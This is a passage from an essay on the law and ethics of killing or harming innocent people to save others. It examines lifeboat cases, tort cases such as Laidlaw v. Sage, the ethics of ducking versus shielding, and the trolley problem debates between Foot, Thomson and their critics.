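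The longboat held 41 people, and the crew threw out about 16. Suppose it could safely carry 25. Unlike Parker, Frank Askin was contributing to the danger, because his weight pushed the boat lower in the water, but so did Holmes's. If adding weight to an overloaded boat makes someone a threat, everyone aboard threatened everyone else, and removing any 16 people of average weight would have had the same effect.

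Thomson's account does not clearly settle whether the crew could throw passengers out. If each passenger was about to violate the others' right not to be killed, so was each sailor, and nobody aboard had a right not to be thrown out. Everyone would then be permitted to fight everyone else. However, Thomson allows that a person who plays only a minimal causal part in a danger may still count as a bystander. Askin made up about a fortieth of the load, and if that makes him a bystander, the crew was not permitted to throw him out.

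People who contribute only slightly to a threat are not always protected from defensive force. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a murderer who holds his victim down in a bath while 110 helpers each pour in a litre of water for a $20 reward. A hundred litres are enough to drown the victim, so no single helper makes a difference, yet it seems permissible for him to kill one of them to escape. The helpers, however, knowingly joined in a murder, whereas the passengers had only got into the boat they were offered.

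Frowe's distinction also favours the passengers. The sea was going to kill the people in the longboat, so a passenger was at most an indirect threat, and Frowe would not allow anyone to kill him for being one unless he was responsible for the danger. Otsuka and McMahan would protect him in the same way.

Passengers and sailors alike were arguably responsible for the threat, because anyone who climbs into a crowded boat can foresee that it may sink. McMahan thinks that if two people share responsibility for a threat and cannot divide the harm, the more responsible one should bear it all, even if the difference is slight. In the longboat, any difference in responsibility counted against the crew, who had gone to sea as paid professionals and were in charge of the boat. Bowen and Goodrich's condition supports the same conclusion. A passenger did nothing impermissible by keeping his seat, but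 a sailor whom the boat did not need may have, if the prosecution was right that sailors must give up their own lives to protect passengers.

Quong's permission would at most have let Holmes and Askin each prefer his own life to the other's. It would not explain why the crew could kill to save passengers who were strangers to them. It might not apply at all, since Askin had as good a claim to his place in the boat as anyone. Throwing him out could again be described in two ways, as taking that place from him or as merely removing his weight, but the choice of description is a weak basis for deciding whether he could be killed.

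None of these accounts gives the crew a convincing plea of private defence, so they would have needed a lesser-evil justification. Killing 16 people to save 25 saves fewer than two lives for each person killed, which would not justify killing 16 people who were safe. The lesser-evil plea therefore depends on showing that the 16 would have drowned anyway.

Private defence becomes more plausible when the danger comes from outside the boat. Suppose that 25 people are in a boat that can carry only 25, and a swimmer tries to climb in. The boat was safe until he reached it, and he may know that his weight will sink it. Nobody could blame him for trying, but on the responsibility account the people aboard have a ground for keeping him off that they lack against one another. By the same reasoning, if either man in the plank of Carneades can plead private defence, it is the one already holding the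 plank, against the swimmer who tries to push him off.

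## Escaping a threat that then strikes someone else

People can often escape a danger without using force against its source, but someone else may suffer instead. Suppose a gunman fires down a crowded corridor. A man in the line of fire might step aside, so that the bullet hits the woman behind him. He might also knock the gun towards her, pull her in front of him as a shield, or trample her because she is standing in the only exit. She threatened nobody, so private defence gives him no right to harm her. Most people would still allow him to step aside but would condemn him for using her as a shield.

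The leading court cases concern pushing a danger away and pulling someone in front of it. English judges discussed the first in *Scott v. Shepherd* (1773), and New York judges considered the second for much of the 1890s in *Laidlaw v. Sage*. Stepping aside has mainly interested philosophers, perhaps because merely moving out of the way gives others little ground to sue. Philosophers have also written most of the analysis of trampling. The closest real incident to trampling is the push that cleared the ladder at Zeebrugge, which never led to a prosecution.

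### The squib in the market

On 28 October 1770 a man named Shepherd threw a lighted squib, a small gunpowder firework, into a covered market in Somerset. It landed by Yates's gingerbread stall. Willis, fearing for himself and the goods, picked it up and threw it across the market. It landed by Ryal's stall, and Ryal threw it on again. It hit Scott in the face and exploded, putting out one of his eyes. Scott sued Shepherd, and the jury found for Scott, according to Petersen's summary of *Scott v. Shepherd*.

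The judges had to decide whether Scott had brought the right kind of lawsuit. He had sued for trespass, which required a direct injury, and Shepherd argued in effect that the injury was indirect because Willis and Ryal had intervened. Three of the four judges ruled for Scott. One of them, Nares, compared Shepherd to someone who turns a mad ox loose in a crowd. Chief Justice De Grey said that Willis and Ryal were not free agents, because they acted "under a compulsive necessity for their own safety". He added that an innocent person who moves a danger from himself to another is justified, and that the blame falls on whoever threw first.

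Blackstone dissented. He thought that Willis and Ryal had used their own judgment, and that Scott could have sued Ryal for trespass. In his view, they were entitled to get rid of the squib but should have taken care not to endanger anyone else. Willis could have brushed it to the ground or thrown it through the market's open sides. Blackstone would have allowed only "inevitable necessity" to justify a trespass against a third person. He was just as strict about killing in his *Commentaries*, where he repeated Hale's maxim.

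De Grey's remarks do not establish a right to pass a danger on, because Scott had not sued Willis or Ryal. De Grey also failed to separate the excuse of not being a free agent from the justification of being entitled to move the danger to someone else. The excuse fits a stallholder with a few seconds to get rid of burning gunpowder, but not someone who had time to look round and threw the squib at Scott anyway. Blackstone's exception might cover a man who could throw it only in Scott's direction, though Blackstone did not discuss that situation.

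### A blow that lands on the wrong person

A defender may also hit a bystander by accident. Blackstone mentioned an old example of a man under attack who raises his staff to defend himself and accidentally strikes someone behind him. Earlier judges had said that the injured person could sue the defender, even though he had acted lawfully.

A Massachusetts court took a different approach in *Brown v. Kendall* (1850), which Van Brunt describes in *Laidlaw v. Sage* (1893). Kendall was trying to separate two fighting dogs when he raised a stick over his shoulder and hit Brown in the eye. The court held that if Kendall was acting lawfully, he was liable only if Brown proved that he had failed to take ordinary care. The same reasoning would protect the man with the staff, although Kendall was not defending himself against an attacker.

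Under the later rule, a blinded bystander bears the loss if the defender was careful and the attacker cannot pay. But a shipowner who carefully saves his ship by damaging a dock has to pay for the damage. This may be because the ship's master chose to put the cost on the dock owner, while Kendall did not mean to hit anybody. That explanation would not excuse a defender who knows he will hit a bystander, as in Feinberg's example of the aggressor who hides behind a child.

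### Russell Sage and the bomb

On 4 December 1891 a stranger named Norcross came to the New York office of the financier Russell Sage and handed him a typed letter, in which he threatened to drop his carpet bag, which contained ten pounds of dynamite, unless Sage gave him $1,200,000. Sage played for time, saying he had an appointment and would be free in about two minutes. Meanwhile William Laidlaw, who had come with a message, walked past them into the anteroom and stood at a table with his back to the door. He knew nothing about the bomb. It went off moments later, killing Norcross and a clerk and severely injuring Laidlaw.

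Laidlaw said that Sage had come up beside him, laid a hand on his shoulder, taken his left hand and gently drawn him 15 to 18 inches to one side, so that his body covered Sage's. Sage then said to Norcross over his shoulder, "If I trust you, why can't you trust me?" The explosion followed at once. Sage swore that he had not touched Laidlaw until after the explosion, and another man in the office supported his account.

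The judge at the first trial dismissed the claim because he saw no proper connection between anything Sage had done and Laidlaw's injuries. Sage's lawyers defended that ruling with the squib case and *Brown v. Kendall*. Van Brunt, writing for the appeal court, answered that the squib case showed at most that Norcross was liable, and that Kendall had hit someone by accident. He said that if Sage had deliberately used Laidlaw as a shield, Sage had wronged him and would have to prove that moving him had not contributed to his injuries at all.

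A second jury found for Laidlaw, but in 1894 the appeal court set the verdict aside because the trial judge had refused to tell the jurors that Sage was not liable if he had acted on a sudden and irresistible impulse. Van Brunt explained that even an instinctive act can be voluntary, so Sage was liable only if he had acted by calculation. A jury could infer this from Laidlaw's account, in which Sage put off answering Norcross until he had what Van Brunt called a "human buffer" in front of him.

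The third jury could not agree. At the fourth trial, the judge told the jurors that Laidlaw had to prove he was hurt worse than he would have been where he first stood, and that he could recover only for the difference. Suppose, with invented figures, that his injuries amounted to $10,000 and that he would have suffered $7,000 worth anyway. He would get $3,000. If he could not show that the move had made any difference, he would get at most a token sum. Because the blast wrecked the whole office, neither side could prove much about the effect of the move, so the result might well depend on which side had the burden of proof.

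Laidlaw won again in 1896, when Patterson, writing for the appeal court, upheld the verdict despite more than two hundred objections from Sage's lawyers. Patterson doubted the witness who had supported Sage, because the man claimed both to have watched Sage and Laidlaw throughout and to have kept his eyes fixed on Norcross.

In *Laidlaw v. Sage* (1899), New York's highest court reversed the judgment and ordered yet another trial. Judge Martin wrote that the evidence that Sage had intentionally moved Laidlaw was very weak. The explosion had badly damaged Laidlaw's memory, and fragments had struck the front of Sage's body, which Laidlaw had supposedly been covering. Even if Sage had moved him, nothing showed that the new spot was more dangerous than the old one. Martin also held that Norcross's act was the *proximate cause* of the injuries, the cause the law treats as responsible, because the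 explosion would have happened whatever Sage did.

The last of these arguments is the least convincing. The question was whether Sage had exposed Laidlaw to more of the explosion, since nobody claimed that he had caused it. Someone who pulls a stranger into the path of a train causes the stranger's injuries even though the train was coming anyway. Martin's doubts about the facts are much more persuasive, because Laidlaw had moved less than two feet, if he had moved at all, in a room where the blast killed or seriously hurt everyone.

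Martin also quoted a textbook's presumption that people who act under pressing danger act involuntarily. The presumption rested on the idea that if one of two men must suffer, "each is justified in doing the best he can for himself". Taken literally, this would let anyone use a human shield. But the court did not need so broad a principle to decide for Sage, and it never held that he could have deliberately used Laidlaw as a shield. Van Brunt's view that doing so would have been a wrong is more useful on that question.

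### Ducking and shielding

The philosophers Christopher Boorse and Roy Sorensen took up the moral question in *Ducking Harm* (1988). They begin with a joke about two campers who meet a hungry bear. One reaches for his running shoes, and when the other objects that nobody can outrun a bear, he replies that he needs only to outrun his friend. Most people think he may run, even though he knows the bear will eat his friend, but may not sacrifice his friend to the bear. In another of their paired cases, a man may leap out of the path of a bullet that then kills the person behind him, but may not grab a bystander to stop it.

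The same number of people die in both versions, and the survivor has the same motive, so the difference must lie in how he escapes. One explanation is that shielding uses a person. Someone who ducks would be just as safe in an empty corridor, whereas someone with a human shield needs the other person's body to stop the bullet. But Willis would also have been just as safe in an empty market, so if use were all that mattered, he could have thrown the squib straight at Scott as freely as he could have stepped away from it. The campers are also a problem for this explanation, because the runner does need his friend. Without him, the bear would catch the runner.

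It may matter more that the man who ducks does nothing to anyone. He leaves the bullet on its course, whereas a man who knocks the gun sideways sends the bullet towards someone it would have missed. This would explain why ducking seems easier to defend than deflecting, at least when only one life is at stake on each side. (The trolley problem deals with redirecting a danger to save a larger number.) The same reasoning also permits the camper to run.

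Suppose that a man sees the gunman and runs behind a stranger, so that the bullet hits her. He has not touched her or changed the bullet's path, but he has put her between himself and the danger as surely as if he had pulled her there. Laidlaw's claim depended on Sage having taken hold of him, which Patterson called technically an assault, so a court might well give this stranger no remedy. Morally, the man seems much closer to someone who grabs a shield than to someone who ducks. It seems to matter both whether he did something to her and whether he used her, and neither factor alone explains every case.

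The objection to shielding also depends on who the shield is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adapts an example from Victor Tadros, a legal philosopher, in which Evelyn and Fred have each hired a hit man to kill Wayne. Both hit men arrive at once, and Wayne can survive only by using Fred as a shield against Evelyn's man and Evelyn as a shield against Fred's. Many people think he may do this, even though neither is responsible for the bullet that he or she stops. If so, using someone's body as a shield is not always wrong. The example differs from Laidlaw's case, however, because Evelyn and Fred had each set out to have Wayne killed, while Laidlaw had come to deliver a message.

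### The unwilling rescuer

A man standing in the path of a bullet protects whoever is behind him. If he had to stay there, he would have to sacrifice his own life to save that person. In common-law countries, he generally has no duty to rescue a stranger, even when rescue would be easy. Weinrib (1980), in *The Case for a Duty to Rescue*, traces this rule to the distinction between inflicting harm and failing to prevent it. The rule has an exception for people in a special relationship with the person in danger.

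The rule has never been popular. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The Duty To Rescue, or How Kind Are Strangers?* (2009) describes what usually happens in the United States when the public learns that bystanders failed to help. Commentators denounce them, and the prosecutor condemns them too but admits having no grounds to charge them. If anyone sues, the judge dismisses the case.

The rule still gives a good reason for letting people duck, since the person behind has no claim to someone else's body as protection. The exception also suggests a limit on ducking, since a bodyguard who ducks may fail in his duty to his client. Under Baldwin's rule in *Holmes*, a sailor may not save himself by stepping aside and leaving a passenger to take the blow.

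Heymann (2023), in *Trolley Problems, Private Necessity, and the Duty to Rescue*, argues that someone whose property a stranger uses in an emergency becomes an unwilling rescuer. The law would not normally require the owner to contribute to a rescue, yet private necessity lets the stranger take that contribution without asking. Heymann finds this tension greater when the contribution is a person's body. If Laidlaw's account was true, Sage made him an unwilling rescuer by using him as a shield without telling him about the danger.

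The two doctrines are easier to reconcile for property than this suggests. Putnam only had to leave the sloop tied up. He did not have to throw Ploof a rope or go out in the storm to help him. The law can consistently forbid people to drive someone back into danger without requiring them to rescue anyone.

That answer does not distinguish the dock from Laidlaw's body, though, because Sage did not ask Laidlaw to do anything either, and Laidlaw was as passive as the dock. The difference is what the unwilling rescuer stands to lose, since money can repair a dock but cannot bring back a man killed by a bomb.

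### People who block the way out

Suppose a man has fainted in the only doorway of a burning building, and the people behind him can get out only by trampling him to death. They do not need him there, since they could also escape if the doorway were empty. But they would kill him themselves, whereas someone who ducks a threat merely leaves it on its course.

Thomson would protect him, as she does the man on the narrow bridge. Other philosophers place him between a threat and a bystander. They argue that because his presence makes it harder for the others to survive, he should bear some of the harm involved in saving them, even though he is not to blame. That might justify the others in breaking his arm as they push past, but it is much harder to see how it could justify killing him to save only one's own life.

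When the injury to the bystander is small, a lesser-evil justification is enough and no special theory is needed. In an example from Rodin's *Justifying Harm*, a man running to save an infant at the edge of a precipice knocks over an innocent bystander, who suffers painful but temporary bruises. Saving a life is worth far more than avoiding a few bruises, so the rescuer is justified, and he can apologise and pay afterwards.

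The same justification might extend to killing if the man in the doorway is blocking a crowd's escape. It might even extend to one person escaping alone if the man will certainly die in the fire, under the tentative exception McMahan makes for people who are already doomed. But the people behind him would need to be sure that he is beyond saving, because trampling him is unnecessary if they could drag him out with them.

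## The trolley view: what matters is how the death is brought about

Most people judge a man who ducks a bullet very differently from a man who pulls a stranger in front of it, even if one person dies in each case. The trolley cases extend this idea to killings that save several lives. They have led to the view that whether a person may kill one innocent person to save five depends on how the killing saves them. If that is right, a rule against all such killings is too strict, and a rule based only on the number of lives saved and lost would permit some killings that are wrong.

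### Foot's tram driver

Foot (1967), in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, imagined a runaway tram whose driver can only choose between two tracks. Five workmen are on one track and one is on the other, and the tram will kill everyone on the track it takes. Edmonds (2025), in *Thought experiment 10*, points out that Foot wrote the article in the year Britain legalised abortion. She was looking for parallels to operations that save a mother but result in the death of the foetus.

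She compared the driver with a judge. A mob will kill five hostages unless someone is executed for a certain crime. The judge does not know who committed it, but he could save the hostages by framing an innocent man. In both cases one man's death would save five, yet most people would tell the driver to steer towards the one man and would be appalled if the judge framed anybody.

The doctrine of double effect offers an explanation, since the judge aims at a death and the driver only foresees one. Foot saw some force in this. The driver does not get down and kill the man on the track with a crowbar if he survives by clinging to the tunnel wall, whereas the judge has to kill the condemned man some other way if he proves hard to hang. But she thought the doctrine gave the wrong answer in another case. A hospital can save five patients by making a certain gas, but this will release lethal fumes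 into the room of a sixth patient, who cannot be moved. His death would be only a side effect, but she still thought the hospital should not make the gas.

Foot's own explanation distinguished negative duties not to harm people, for example by killing or robbing them, from positive duties to help them. The driver will injure someone whichever way he steers, so his negative duties conflict and he should do the least injury he can. The judge and the hospital would have to injure one person to help others, and the duty not to injure is normally stricter than the duty to help. Even parents, who have one of the strictest duties to help, may not commit murder to feed their starving children.

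Foot thought that when the choice is only about whom to help, we should save the greater number. If one patient needs a whole dose of a scarce drug and five others each need a fifth of it, the doctor should save the five. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe disagreed in a reply in the same journal. She thought it reasonable to save the five, but argued that none of them could complain if the doctor gave the drug to the one, because none of them had been owed it. If Anscombe is right, people have no general duty to save the greater number even when they can do so without harming anyone, so killing to save more lives needs a stronger justification than the number of lives saved.

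### The passer-by and the surgeon

In a 1976 paper, Judith Jarvis Thomson asked what it could mean to say that killing is worse than letting die. A teaching handout on the paper, *Thomson, Killing, Letting Die, and the Trolley Problem* (2022), gives two cases that philosophers use to deny that killing is worse. Alfred wants his wife dead and puts cleaning fluid in her coffee. Bert also wants his wife dead, and when she puts cleaning fluid in her own coffee by mistake, he withholds the antidote. Bert seems as bad as Alfred, but this does not show that killing is never worse than letting die.

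Thomson (1985), in *The Trolley Problem*, replaced Foot's judge with a transplant surgeon, much like the doctor in Teuber's example. Two of his patients need a lung each, two need a kidney each and one needs a heart, and all five will die today without them. A healthy young man in for a check-up is a perfect match, but he refuses to give up his life. Nearly everyone agrees that the surgeon may not cut him up. Foot could explain this easily, because the surgeon would kill one person if he operated but only let five die if he did not, whereas the trolley driver will kill somebody whatever he does.

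Thomson then changed the case so that the driver has fainted and a passer-by is standing next to a switch that will turn the trolley. If the passer-by does nothing, she lets five people die but kills nobody. Foot's distinction therefore seems to imply that she must not throw the switch, just as the surgeon must not operate. Thomson thought the passer-by was allowed to throw it, and concluded that the difference between killing and letting die could not explain why the surgeon must not operate.

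She also imagined that the surgeon had caused the patients' illnesses himself by giving them the wrong drug. If they die, he will have killed five people, but he is still not permitted to kill the young man to save them. The same would apply to a captain whose recklessness left his crew starving. He might be to blame for several deaths if he did nothing, but he would have no more right than anyone else to kill one of the crew.

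Surveys have found that most people share these judgments. The legal scholar John Mikhail, whose figures the philosopher Howard Nye cites, found that 92 per cent of his subjects thought the transplant wrong and 90 per cent thought turning the trolley permissible. The contrast is therefore not peculiar to philosophers, though the agreement does not explain or justify the contrast.

### Using a person and redirecting a threat

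One explanation is that the surgeon uses the young man, while the passer-by does not use the workman on the side-track. Thomson suggested testing this by imagining that the victim vanishes just before the killer acts. The passer-by could still save the five, but the surgeon could not.

Thomson then described a side-track that loops back and joins the main track from the other direction. The one workman is so large that his body will stop the trolley. If he vanished, the trolley would go round the loop and hit the five, so the passer-by needs him there to save them. Some people are less comfortable about turning the trolley in this case, but Thomson could not believe that an extra bit of track made a major moral difference. If she was right, it is sometimes permissible to kill someone whose body is needed to save others. Foot's hospital creates the opposite difficulty, because making the gas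 seems wrong even though the sixth patient is not needed to save the others.

Someone who thinks that using the victim is decisive can answer that turning the trolley onto the loop is also wrong. That answer is consistent, but it means that whether the killing is permissible depends on a stretch of track the trolley will never reach.

Thomson's own explanation in 1985 had two conditions. The passer-by saves the five by redirecting an existing threat from them to one person, and the means she uses do not themselves infringe any of that person's important rights. To illustrate the requirement of an existing threat, Thomson imagined poisonous fumes drifting towards a hospital room with five patients. She thought it permissible to deflect the fumes towards a room with only one. But if a collapsing ceiling threatened the five, and propping it up would release new fumes into the other room, she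 thought it would be wrong to prop it up.

The condition about rights comes from the footbridge case. You are standing on a bridge over the track next to a very large man, and only his weight would stop the trolley. If you push him off, you make the trolley threaten him instead of the five, so you redirect an existing threat. But pushing someone off a bridge infringes his rights even if he lands unhurt, whereas turning a trolley onto a side-track would not wrong the workman there if the trolley missed him.

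Thomson added that only a *stringent* right, meaning an especially strong one, blocks the rescue. If the passer-by had to borrow the workman's nail file to work the switch, most people would still let her turn the trolley. The answer is less clear when the right comes from a promise. In another of Thomson's cases, a mayor has put picnic tables on a disused side-track and guaranteed that no trolley will ever use it. A hospital patient is eating lunch there when the mayor, standing beside the switch, has to decide whether to turn the trolley. Thomson thought that he plainly may not, and was surprised that some people disagreed.

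Her two conditions fit most people's reactions well, but she admitted that she did not see why people may redirect an existing danger but not create a new one. She also thought that the passer-by infringes the workman's right to life by turning the danger onto him without asking him. That would explain why people feel uneasy about throwing the switch and why many think nobody has to.

### Thomson's change of mind

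In 2008 Thomson decided that the passer-by may not turn the trolley after all. She imagined a switch with three settings. The passer-by can leave the trolley to hit the five, send it to the right, where it will kill one workman, or send it to the left, where it will kill the passer-by herself. Thomson thought it outrageous for the passer-by to save the five by killing the workman when she could save them by giving up her own life. Morality does not require that sacrifice of her, so she may let the five die.

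In the ordinary case the passer-by cannot choose to die in the workman's place, but most people would not do so even if they could. Thomson argued that they could not decently force someone else to make a sacrifice they would refuse to make themselves. The rare person who would have sacrificed herself must still leave the switch alone, because the workman has not agreed to die and has no duty to. Thomson thought the driver was different because he will unjustly kill five people unless he turns the trolley. She had returned to Foot's explanation and no longer saw any trolley problem to solve.

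In *Thomson's Trolley Switch*, Shaver (2011) objects that someone's unwillingness to make a sacrifice reflects on her character and does not settle what she may do. Suppose a selfish woman would not accept a blackened toenail to save five people. If she can save them only by blackening a stranger's toenail, she ought to do it, even though it is unseemly for her to demand a sacrifice she would not make herself.

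In *Who Turned the Trolley?*, Kamm (2013) gives examples with larger losses. She thinks a person may put a shield around the five even though the trolley will bounce off it and kill someone else, and even though he would not have used the shield if the trolley were going to bounce towards him. This example will not persuade someone who already doubts that the passer-by may turn the trolley. A better example is that the owner of a spare life preserver may use it to save five drowning people and leave a sixth to drown, though he would not have to give up the one keeping him afloat. As Kamm recognises, the owner lets the sixth person die rather than killing him, but the example is enough to show that people may sometimes impose a loss they would not accept.

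Kamm also argues that Thomson gave the driver too much freedom. Suppose the driver can avoid killing the five only by pressing a button that tips a man off a footbridge into the trolley's path. If it is always better to kill one than to kill five, he should press it, but pressing it seems as bad as the transplant. Even someone about to kill five people is not permitted to use every means of killing fewer.

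Thomson's argument changed some people's minds. In *Self-Sacrifice and the Trolley Problem*, Di Nucci asked 152 people what they should do at the switch. Of those who saw the ordinary case first, 67 per cent said they would turn the trolley, compared with 39 per cent of those who had just considered the version with self-sacrifice. In a third group, who first considered a case with a stranger on each of two side-tracks, 56 per cent said they would turn it in the ordinary case.

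These figures give Thomson less support than they appear to. The third group had only 32 members, and a gap as large as that between 56 and 39 per cent would arise by chance about one time in ten. Di Nucci also asked what people should do, not what they may do, so someone who thought both choices permissible could have answered that she would do nothing.

Thomson's argument applies more directly to the lifeboat cases than to the ordinary switch case. The passer-by at the switch cannot take the workman's place, but Dudley could have offered his own body and chose to kill Parker instead. If Shaver and Kamm are right, having that option does not by itself make the killing wrong. It does make it hard for Dudley to claim that he only accepted that somebody had to die.

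### The lifeboats and the trolley cases side by side

The table compares the killings in the best-known cases. It assumes that the *William Brown*'s longboat would have sunk with everyone aboard, which was never certain, and that the man who loses the plank was on it first.

| Case | Is the victim used? | Does the victim add to the danger? | Would the victim die anyway? | Does the killer benefit? | Saved and killed |
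|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Mignonette* | Yes, as food | No | Probably | Yes | 3 saved, 1 killed |
| *William Brown* | No | Yes, by weight, like everyone aboard | Yes, if the boat would have sunk | Yes | About 25 saved, 16 killed |
| Plank | No | No, but he occupies the only refuge | No | Yes | 1 saved, 1 killed |
| Conjoined twins | No | Yes, by straining her sister's heart | Yes, probably within months | No | 1 saved, 1 killed |
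| Switch | No | No | No | No | 5 saved, 1 killed |
| Surgeon | Yes, for organs | No | No | No | 5 saved, 1 killed |

The killing of Parker most resembles the surgeon's case. Dudley needed Parker's body, as the surgeon needs the young man's, and Parker had done nothing to make the others hungry. Dudley also introduced a new danger, the knife, rather than redirecting an existing one from the crew to Parker. Cutting someone's throat infringes about as stringent a right as there is. The killing therefore fails both of Thomson's conditions from 1985.

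Someone can therefore condemn Dudley and still think that the passer-by may throw the switch. Coleridge held that people may not kill an innocent person to save their own lives, but the passer-by's life is not in danger, so *Dudley and Stephens* does not settle her case. Lord Mackay's argument in *Howe* is a greater obstacle to justifying her act, because he doubted that the law should ever let an individual choose which innocent person dies.

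The comparison with the surgeon is unfair to Dudley in one respect, because the young man at the clinic is healthy, whereas Parker would probably have died before the others. A fairer comparison would have the surgeon kill one of his five patients. The patient with the failing heart will die today in any case, and his two lungs and two kidneys could save the other four. Hallborg (1997) notes in *Comparing Harms* that Thomson set aside the idea of cutting up one patient to supply the rest in a later book. Many people who would never kill the healthy visitor may hesitate over this patient. Anyone who still refuses to kill him must think it wrong to use a person's body in this way even when he is about to die and several others could live.

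Foot thought it mattered a great deal whether the victim would die anyway. In her example, a party of cavers lets a fat man lead the way out, and he gets stuck in the mouth of the cave while floodwater rises behind him. The others have a stick of dynamite. If his head is inside the cave, he will drown with them, and she thought it reasonable to blow him up. If his head is outside and rescuers will eventually free him, blowing him up would kill a man who could otherwise have lived.

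Foot took a similar view of sailors who throw someone out of a foundering boat, and of Dudley and Stephens. If it were certain that everyone would otherwise die, she thought it would be better to save some than none, though she would respect a person who preferred to die. The only conflict would be over whom to save. So she did not think that the surgeon's case settled the *Mignonette* case. Her doubts about Dudley concerned the facts, since a ship picked the men up soon afterwards.

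The killing of Frank Askin is more like the footbridge case, although the crew had no use for his body and the sea that drowned him already threatened everyone in the longboat. They saved themselves by throwing him overboard, and on Thomson's account this infringed a stringent right. Pushing a man off a plank would infringe the same right.

Her conditions would also rule out separating the conjoined twins, because cutting Mary's artery was at least as serious an intrusion as pushing a man off a bridge. Yet many people who reject the transplant accept the separation, probably because the workman, the young man at the clinic and the man on the footbridge, unlike Mary, are healthy and play no part in the danger. Foot suggested that it may matter whether the victim is uninvolved in the disaster and whether his presence threatens the others. A rule drawn from cases about healthy outsiders may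 be unreliable for a victim who is doomed or whose body is endangering someone else.

### Hallborg and Christie on the legal defence

Hallborg treats the trolley cases as choices between evils, like those covered by the Model Penal Code's necessity defence. He denies that our judgments depend on whether someone diverts an old threat or creates a new one, and he gives only a minor role to the insult of using someone. He puts more weight on whether the two harms are commensurate, meaning that they can be ranked against each other. He thinks they are not commensurate if one choice will certainly kill the smaller group while the other might not kill the larger.

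On that test Dudley's plea fails, since Parker was certain to die from the knife and the others would only probably have starved. But applied strictly, the test would rule out killing while there was any hope of rescue. It seems possible to compare one certain death with three that are 99 per cent likely, even if it is hard to say how many likely deaths would justify a certain one.

Hallborg also discusses the real case of the American submarine *Squalus*, which flooded during a test dive off New Hampshire in May 1939, in water 230 feet deep. Its commander, Lieutenant Naquin, had the interior hatches closed to keep water out of the remaining compartments, and half the crew died behind them. A court of inquiry praised his leadership. Hallborg is unsure whether it matters more that Naquin hastened some deaths to prevent others or that he could not have saved the men in the flooding compartments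 anyway. Unlike Dudley, Naquin was shutting out the sea and did not attack anyone or need their bodies.

Foot supported her view of the hospital gas case by remarking that the dead patient's relatives would presumably win a lawsuit. Hallborg has a good reply from tort law. In *Vincent*, a shipowner had to pay for damage his crew were right to cause, so a duty to pay does not prove that an act was wrong. Hallborg thinks even someone who rightly turned the trolley might owe compensation and then be entitled to recover it from the trolley company.

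Christie rejects Thomson's 1985 conclusion about the switch. He holds that nobody acting in a private capacity may ever intentionally kill an innocent person to save a greater number. He also points out that *Vincent*, which the Model Penal Code's commentary cites in support of the Code's defence, was nothing like a trolley case.

His limit to private people has some appeal. A railway employee who controls a switch has the job of deciding where trains go and must answer to an employer for the decision. Thomson noticed the difference between a driver, whom the company has made responsible for safety, and a stranger near the track, but she thought in 1985 that the stranger could take charge. Official authority cannot be the whole answer, because the German constitutional court would not let even a minister order the destruction of a hijacked aircraft with innocent passengers aboard.

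Whether Christie's ban covers the passer-by also depends on what he means by "intentionally". It does if the word includes deaths she knows she will cause, but not if it includes only deaths she aims at. The same is true of Kentucky's exclusion of intentional homicide. Missouri has a similar exclusion, according to Hallborg, whereas the passer-by would very probably have a defence under the Model Penal Code.

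### Certainties that no court has

Trolley cases are set up so that the brakes will not recover, none of the workmen can jump clear, and the person at the switch knows all this. Critics complain that nobody is ever so well informed. Foot similarly remarked of the lifeboat cases that such certainty hardly ever exists in real life, though she thought medicine sometimes came close.

Kamm defends artificial cases as a kind of experiment. Philosophers change one feature and hold everything else fixed, so any difference in judgment must come from that feature. This is a good reason to stipulate certainty when asking whether use or redirection matters. But a rule supported by such cases may not work when the facts are in doubt.

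Uncertainty affects the switch and the surgeon differently. Suppose the five workmen have a 50 per cent chance of escaping the trolley, and the one workman would have the same chance if it were turned towards him. Turning it reduces the expected number of deaths from 2.5 to 0.5, a gain of 2. Now suppose each transplant has a 50 per cent chance of working. The operation reduces the expected number of deaths from 5 to 3.5, a gain of only 1.5, because the young man dies for certain and 2.5 patients die on average. In both original cases, the gain was 4. Doubt therefore counts more heavily against a rescuer who needs the victim's death, as Dudley did, but the difference is too small to explain why people accept the switch and find the transplant appalling.

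Some legal writers think that driverless cars will make these questions practical. Heymann, who compares the workman on the side-track to an involuntary rescuer, expects the technology to force society to decide how to make the trade-offs. Goodall (2016), in *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management*, thinks the comparison with trolleys is misleading, because a car's software works with probabilities. It may estimate a 90 per cent chance that there is a pedestrian on the pavement and a 70 per cent chance that she will step into the road. He wants engineers to multiply the severity of each possible accident by its likelihood and compare the totals. That method still raises a question of fairness. A car driving between a lorry and a small car might be safest overall if it kept closer to the small car. Over millions of miles, people in small cars would then have slightly more crashes,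 although they never agreed to the extra risk.

*Homicide by Necessity* observes that judges find the choice of whom and how many to kill so unsettling that they sometimes avoid it, and cites the special verdict in *Dudley and Stephens* as an example. A court also has to deal with uncertainty after somebody has died, so its rules on mistake would matter a great deal in a real trolley case. The passer-by might turn the trolley and kill the workman before learning that the five had already seen it and were stepping off the track. The Model Penal Code's allowance for honest mistakes could still protect her from a murder conviction, but Baldwin's direction in *Holmes* would leave her with no defence.

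## Whether the person to be sacrificed may fight back

Suppose Richard Parker had woken as Dudley bent over him, and had stabbed Dudley to death. Private defence usually covers only force against an *unlawful* threat. If necessity justified Dudley in killing Parker, the attack was lawful and Parker's resistance looks like murder, though most people would say that he had defended himself. If necessity only excused Dudley, or gave him no defence, the attack was unlawful and Parker could resist.

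The legal philosopher Lon Fuller gave this argument to a fictional judge, Tatting, in *The Case of the Speluncean Explorers* (1949). Five starving explorers are trapped in a cave, and four of them kill and eat the fifth, Whetmore, after a throw of dice. Another judge, Foster, would acquit them, partly because he thinks they were beyond the reach of ordinary law and were exercising rights under their own agreement. Tatting asks what would follow if Whetmore had drawn a hidden revolver and shot them when they attacked. He says that on Foster's reasoning Whetmore would be a murderer, with no better claim to self-defence than a condemned prisoner who strikes down the hangman. Tatting finds this intolerable and rejects that part of Foster's reasoning.

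Parker had agreed to nothing, so it would be even harder to call him a murderer if he had killed Dudley while fighting back. Anyone who thinks Dudley was justified must either call Parker a murderer in that case or deny that people always have to submit to lawful force.

### Two Australian rules

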